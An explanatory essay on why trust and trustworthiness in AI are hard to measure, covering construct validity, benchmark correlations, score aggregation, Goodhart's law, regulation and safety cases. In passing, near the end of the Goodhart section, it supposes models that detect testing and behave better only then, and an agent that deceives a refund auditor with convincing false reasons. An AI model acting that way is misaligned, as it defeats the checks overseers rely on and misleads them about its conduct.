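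Ratings are also hard to interpret as measurements of trust. Benk and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Two groups of passengers might give self-driving cars the same score even if one group risks arriving late and the other risks being killed.

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how trustworthy a system is. People who trust a system too much may use it for tasks it does badly, and those who trust it too little may ignore good advice. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers need evidence about the system as well as the questionnaire. If customers' average trust in the shop's agent rises from 5 to 6, the manager has to check the agent's refunds to tell whether the increase is justified.

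## Why is there no agreed measure of trustiness?

The shop's manager can use a questionnaire to find out how much customers trust the agent, but she would also like a number for how much trust it deserves. If trustiness were a property like temperature, somebody could build an instrument to measure it. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, but no convergence on definitions or models.

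### How temperature became measurable

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and "indicator" for an observable sign of it, such as a correct answer to a puzzle. If trustiness is a construct, its indicators might include how often the agent decides refunds correctly and how well staff can follow its reasons.

Temperature once had no agreed measure either. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how people started with the vague idea that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that different observers got the same reading from it, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually physicists explained the expansion by the motion of tiny particles. People first trusted the thermometer because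 it agreed with their sense of touch, but it turned out to be so much better that they no longer use touch to correct it.

A concept that starts out vague can still be measured well. The thermometer succeeded because the various signs of heat were consistent with one another, and became more so as instruments improved.

Many constructs have no established measure to check against. For these, Cronbach and Meehl recommended testing a whole pattern of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. In one of their examples, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense each student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with the students' career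 aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

A vendor who sold a trustiness score for refund agents would have to make similar predictions. Agents with higher scores should pay fewer improper refunds over the next year and need fewer corrections from staff, and the score shouldn't depend on how warmly an agent writes. The shop could check these predictions, but if one failed, the fault could lie in the score or in the theory behind the prediction. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out this ambiguity for any construct with a weak theory in *The Measurement Revolution?*.

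The theory of trustiness is very weak. Suppose one agent explains its decisions clearly but makes more mistakes, while another is more accurate but nobody can follow its reasoning. People disagree about which deserves more trust, so they disagree about which should get the higher score.

Psychologists often neglect this work too. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

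### Testing a trustiness score

Social scientists call a measure reliable if it gives the same result when the thing it measures hasn't changed. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) mention an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching almost certainly hadn't changed that much. The manager couldn't use a trustiness score that jumped like this for the same version of the shop's agent.

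Asking a language model for the score may produce exactly this problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models rated the trustworthiness of software on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings varied widely between equivalent inputs and differed from the reference scores by 0.40 to 0.60 on average. Someone who answered 0.5 every time could never be wrong by more than 0.5, so the worst models did worse than that. (The software consisted of ordinary web applications, but there is no obvious reason why AI agents would be easier to rate.)

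A score can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. For example, everyone who counts the pages in an agent's documentation should get the same number, but that number may not measure how transparent the agent is. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree.

One test of a measure is convergent validity, which requires different measures of the same construct to agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add that the methods should be as different as possible. They cite a study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, so the results depended far more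 on the method used than on the trait being measured.

A trustiness score would pass this test if, for example, an audit of old refunds and a panel of experts reading the agents' conversations ranked the agents in much the same order. Agreement between two scores that rely on the same benchmark would prove little. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about programs that predict reoffending. Two programs may give similar results because both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and so repeat the same mistake.

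AI benchmarks for the same concept can rank models differently, even when the concept is narrower than trustiness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety concepts such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Some of them may be bad, or researchers may mean different things by words like "bias". Either would be a problem for a trustiness score, which would presumably have to combine several of these concepts.

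The other main test is discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Buyers may read a high score as evidence of fairness when it could mainly reflect the model's reasoning ability.

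A trustiness score could similarly turn out to measure general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that standard statistical methods for extracting a common ability from many benchmark results often produce little more than a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns's method, which treats size separately, was better at predicting results on new tests. In the Princeton study, the six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. Some correlation between ability and trustiness is reasonable because an incompetent agent doesn't deserve much trust, but without an agreed theory nobody knows how much would be too much.

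Jacobs and Wallach also ask what happens when people use a measure. American hospitals used programs to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these programs measured need by the cost of a patient's care. But hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, because black patients had less access to care. In one program, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were black. The shop would make a similar mistake if it measured wrong decisions by counting complaints. Customers who write English badly may give up without complaining, which would make an agent that treats them unfairly look better than it is.

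### How researchers define and measure trustworthiness

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading AI ethics conferences. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 papers and kept the 43 that studied the concept rather than just mentioning it.

The definitions had seven themes. Some papers based trustworthiness on transparency, some on reliability and technical robustness, some on audits and compliance with rules, and some on ethical matters such as fairness. The remaining themes were how human a system seems, its effects on society, and existing models such as one from management research that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Of the characteristics in an international standard, transparency appeared in 21 papers, robustness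 in four and reliability in three. Engineers mostly publish elsewhere, so these counts don't measure how much researchers in general care about robustness.

The measures varied as much as the definitions. Researchers measured perceived trustworthiness with questionnaires or by recording how often participants gave the same answer as the AI system. They measured actual trustworthiness mostly with technical metrics such as precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). Other papers relied on interviews, documentation or ethical review.

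Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for confusing trust with the properties that justify it. Agreement with the AI is an example, because a participant who copies every answer without thinking will agree with it every time, however bad the AI is.

They also found that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit evidence that their measures worked as intended, though in their discussion they understate this as "nearly half". Even classifying the papers was difficult. When three of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, their average agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding.

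Better statistics can't settle this disagreement, because much of it concerns values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who seem to disagree about which formula measures fairness often disagree about what fairness is. Similarly, a regulator who mainly wants robustness and a rejected borrower who mainly wants reasons may agree on every measurement of the bank's system and still disagree about how trustworthy it is.

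### Adding up the scores

Suppose the bank is choosing between two systems and already has good scores, from 0 to 1, for three qualities:

| | Robustness | Transparency | Predictability | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, B wins. If the bank cares most about robustness and very little about transparency, A wins easily. Even moving 8 percentage points from transparency to robustness, starting from equal weights, puts A slightly ahead.

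The result also depends on the scales used. Suppose the robustness score is the share of test decisions that a system gets right, and guessing would get half of them right. The bank might reasonably decide that guessing should score 0. A's robustness then becomes 0.8 and B's 0.2, and A wins by 0.57 to 0.53 with the same systems and the same equal weights.

An average can also hide a disqualifying fault. Razin and Alexander describe the Patriot, an American missile-defence system, which intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had enough time to stop both attacks but had learned to trust the system. Friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights, and the Patriot did not shoot down more than 99.9 per cent of them. Averaging that rate with its perfect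 record against missiles would give a score of almost 1.

Researchers have borrowed methods from decision analysis to deal with such problems. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, propose four steps:

- Arrange the relevant qualities in a tree, with trustworthiness at the root and specific, measurable qualities at the tips.
- Choose a measurement for each of the specific qualities.
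- Convert the results to a common scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how satisfied the people concerned would be with each result.
- Combine the results with a formula that reflects which compromises those people would accept.

The usual formula is a weighted sum, but it assumes that the qualities contribute independently. In practice they often overlap. The TAID Working Group's list of definitions for military AI, for instance, measures resilience by the average time a system takes to recover from a failure. It measures availability as

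availability = average time to failure / (average time to failure + average time to recovery)

A system that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes an hour to recover has an availability of 0.99. A weighted sum that includes both availability and recovery time counts recovery time twice, because availability already depends on it.

Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest the Choquet integral, a formula that gives a weight to every group of qualities as well as to each one alone. Suppose the bank thinks that robustness and predictability overlap a good deal. It gives each a weight of 0.45 alone but only 0.5 together. Transparency alone gets 0.4, and all three together get 1. System A scores at least 0.2 on everything, at least 0.7 on robustness and predictability, and 0.9 on robustness, so its total is

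0.2 × 1 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.45 = 0.54

B scores at least 0.6 on everything and 0.8 on transparency, so it gets 0.6 × 1 + (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.68. B leads by more than it did with equal weights because A no longer gets full credit for two overlapping strengths.

This is an improvement if the bank knows how the qualities overlap, but the bank has to choose many more weights. Three qualities need six weights, not counting the one for all three together, and the twelve characteristics in the international standard would need 4,094. Mattioli and colleagues had not settled on how to combine the scores when they published their proposal.

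A simpler remedy is to set a minimum for each quality. If the bank must be able to explain every refusal, it might require at least 0.5 for transparency and rule out A however robust it is. Minimums would also have helped with the Patriot if somebody had set a strict enough limit on attacks on friendly aircraft. But the right minimum, like the right weights, depends on the use. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no true value against which to check how much trustworthiness a score for performance or explainability represents.

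### When developers aim at the score

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once the authorities rely on them to control the economy. The same thing happens with many other measures, and people now call it Goodhart's law.

Suppose the shop notices that agents which give longer explanations make fewer mistakes, because their developers took care over both the explanations and the accuracy. It starts choosing agents by the length of their explanations. Vendors then train their agents to write more, which is much easier than making them more accurate. Before long, the length of an agent's explanations hardly indicates its accuracy.

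Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Kearns cites 2025 research showing that companies also distorted its rankings by reporting their results selectively. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It then advertised second place for a version tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it.

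Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every test is honest. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically shifts each one's rating by 10 points up or down. The best of the 27 will, on average, score about 20 points above its true rating. If the company publishes only that result, nobody can tell that luck raised it.

Vendors would be especially tempted to game a trustiness score because it would directly influence sales. Razin and Alexander note that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whether or not their systems deserve it. The TAID Working Group suggests basing a transparency score partly on how comprehensive the documentation is, so a vendor could raise that score by writing more documentation without changing the system. Models that detect when they are being tested could also score higher without behaving any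 better in use.

Evaluators can make this harder by keeping test questions secret, replacing them regularly and requiring companies to report every result. They can also check outcomes that are difficult to fake. For example, the shop could have a person investigate 100 randomly chosen refunds each month. But an agent trained to do well in these checks might learn to deceive the investigator, perhaps by writing a convincing reason for an improper refund.

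### What official texts define and what they leave open

Governments and standards bodies have tried to say what trustworthy AI is. The main texts are the 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which is voluntary, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, and the European Union's AI Act. Someone who wanted to apply them to the bank's lending system would still have a lot to decide:

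| Text | What it asks for or defines | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | How to measure each one, and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances" | Which circumstances to test |
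| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output | How much understanding is sufficient |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What level is appropriate |

NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics, and says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Taken literally, this means the bank should compare systems by their lowest score, which is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. But this ignores all the other scores, so a system with 0.2 for every quality would rank equal to A.

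NIST also uses a less demanding definition of robustness, from another international standard, which requires a system to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A machine can satisfy this definition, but only because the definition doesn't specify which circumstances. Predictability isn't among NIST's seven characteristics. The TAID Working Group defines it, but its entry for how to measure it is "None".

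The AI Act doesn't define transparency or robustness, though its preamble describes both in general terms. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that cover, among other things, a system's accuracy and robustness and any known circumstances that could affect them. These instructions go to the organisation using the system, such as a bank, rather than to the person affected, such as a borrower, who has a separate and more limited right to an explanation. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, but it sets no minimum figures. Under Article 9, developers must test their systems against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but they choose the thresholds themselves to suit the system's purpose.

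This vagueness is justified because no single number would suit everything the high-risk rules cover, which includes credit scoring, marking exams and parts of medical devices. An error rate that would be excellent in predicting loan defaults could be intolerable in a device that controls a patient's breathing.

European lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in the details. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard may presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed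 uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

A draft standard gives companies no legal protection until CEN and CENELEC finish it and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Even finished standards for accuracy and robustness may mostly describe how to choose and justify a threshold, because the same text has to apply to many industries. They could still help a lot by making companies report comparable tests.

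### Profiles, safety cases and single scores

An obvious alternative is to publish the separate measurements and leave out the total. A profile of the shop's agent might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Question | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide refunds correctly? | 97% of 1,000 requests | Domestic orders, spring 2026 |
| Does it decide the same way when someone rewords the complaint? | 94% of 500 pairs | Rewordings written by staff |
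| Can staff predict its decisions? | 88%, against 80% for always guessing "refund" | Ten employees, 200 messages |
| Can it pay more than £200 at once? | No, because separate code blocks the payment | All requests |
| How does it handle orders from abroad? | Not tested | – |

The last row may be the most useful, and an average would leave it out. A profile also lets people with different values use the same evidence. The manager may look first at accuracy, while a consumer group may look first at whether customers with the same complaint get the same answer.

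Mattioli and colleagues show how to draw a profile as a radar chart, with one spoke for each quality. They admit that the chart, which makes two systems easy to compare, doesn't show how the qualities depend on one another. Readers may also judge by the area of the shape, which can change with the order of the spokes.

A profile doesn't show whether the results are good enough for the job. For that, engineers in several dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for its offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

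The shop could write a smaller version for its agent. It might claim that the agent can safely handle domestic refunds without approval, because no single mistake can cost more than £200, mistakes are rare, and staff will notice if they become more common. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence. The payment code has to enforce the limit, the audit of 1,000 requests has to show a low error rate, and someone has to actually look at the monthly checks. A critic can then attack a particular step, perhaps by pointing out that a fraudster could make a hundred separate refund claims of £199, which would force the shop to add a limit per customer.

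Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks hard about safety. In 2006, 14 people died when a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that writes the safety case for its own product has an even stronger motive to assume the product is safe. Independent reviewers help only if they have the time and authority to reject the case.

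Buyers and regulators still have good reasons to want a single score. A small shop can't study 30 long profiles, and if it tries, it may just pick the agent with the most appealing marketing. Regulators need clear, enforceable thresholds, and a public score can push vendors to improve. Even if a score is arbitrary, people still have to make a decision. Someone who chooses between two agents after reading their profiles also weighs their qualities, but without writing the weights down.

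Some rating schemes try to combine the strengths of both approaches. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars, gives each one up to five stars but requires a minimum result in every area it assesses, so excellent protection for the driver can't make up for terrible protection for pedestrians. It also publishes the separate results. A score for refund agents alone could work the same way if its makers published the weights and minimums and kept checking it against real refunds. The shop could then use the score to narrow the 30 agents to three and read those three profiles carefully.
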